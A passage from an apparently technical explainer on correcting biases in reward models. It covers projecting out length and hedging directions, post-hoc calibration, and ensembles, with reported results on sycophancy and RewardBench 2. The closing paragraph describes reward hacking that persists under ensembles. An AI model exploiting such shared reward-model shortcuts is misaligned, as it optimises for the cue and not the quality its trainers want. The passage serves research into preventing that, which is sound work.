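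$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear, so that the score is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, the new score is the old one minus $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The correction measures the cue in the model's internal state and subtracts it in proportion to the weight the model gave it. Changing the last layer's weights from $w$ to $w - (w^\top p)\,p$ has the same effect, so the projection is a limited form of last-layer editing. It only sets the weight along $p$ to zero, whereas retraining on balanced data can adjust every weight in the layer.

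The probe reduced length bias in both directions on the maths problems. It also worked on RewardBench 2, which contains other kinds of question. For the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised long correct solutions, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not count this as a meaningful loss because it is within a five-point margin. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

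A probe for expressions of doubt reduced the models' bias against hedged answers. Fein and colleagues also tested whether models preferred high stated confidence on questions they got right and low stated confidence on questions they got wrong. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The second model's preference for confident statements had carried useful information, which the projection removed along with the bias. Removing only half of each direction avoided this loss.

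The method failed on sycophancy. It couldn't make the models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and signals the model needs share the same direction. They call such biases "high-complexity" and include the preference for particular language models' styles in this category.

Post-hoc calibration is simpler and needs only the reward model's scores and a measurement of the cue. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it. But this removes the whole association between score and length, including any part that exists because better answers are longer. Lamparth and colleagues examined the method's effects on five reward models.

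Fein and colleagues compared their probe with post-hoc calibration by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to general instructions. The probe, built from separate prompts of the same kind, reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models, and it did better than post-hoc calibration on both measures. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing the best of 64 answers tests the probe under optimisation, but more mildly than reinforcement learning would, and the measures wouldn't detect whether the bias had shifted to another cue, such as confident tone.

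### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines several reward models by taking their average or lowest score. It can be used without knowing the cue, and *Helping or Herding?* tested it with both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning. But averaging doesn't remove a shortcut that the members share. Suppose five models trained on the same kind of pairs have weights on length that vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average still has a weight of about 0.3, and only the standard deviation shrinks, to about 0.045. Using the lowest score doesn't help either if every member prefers the longer answer.

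In the experiments in *Helping or Herding?*, some reward hacking persisted with ensembles of reward models because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained members learned from the same preference data.
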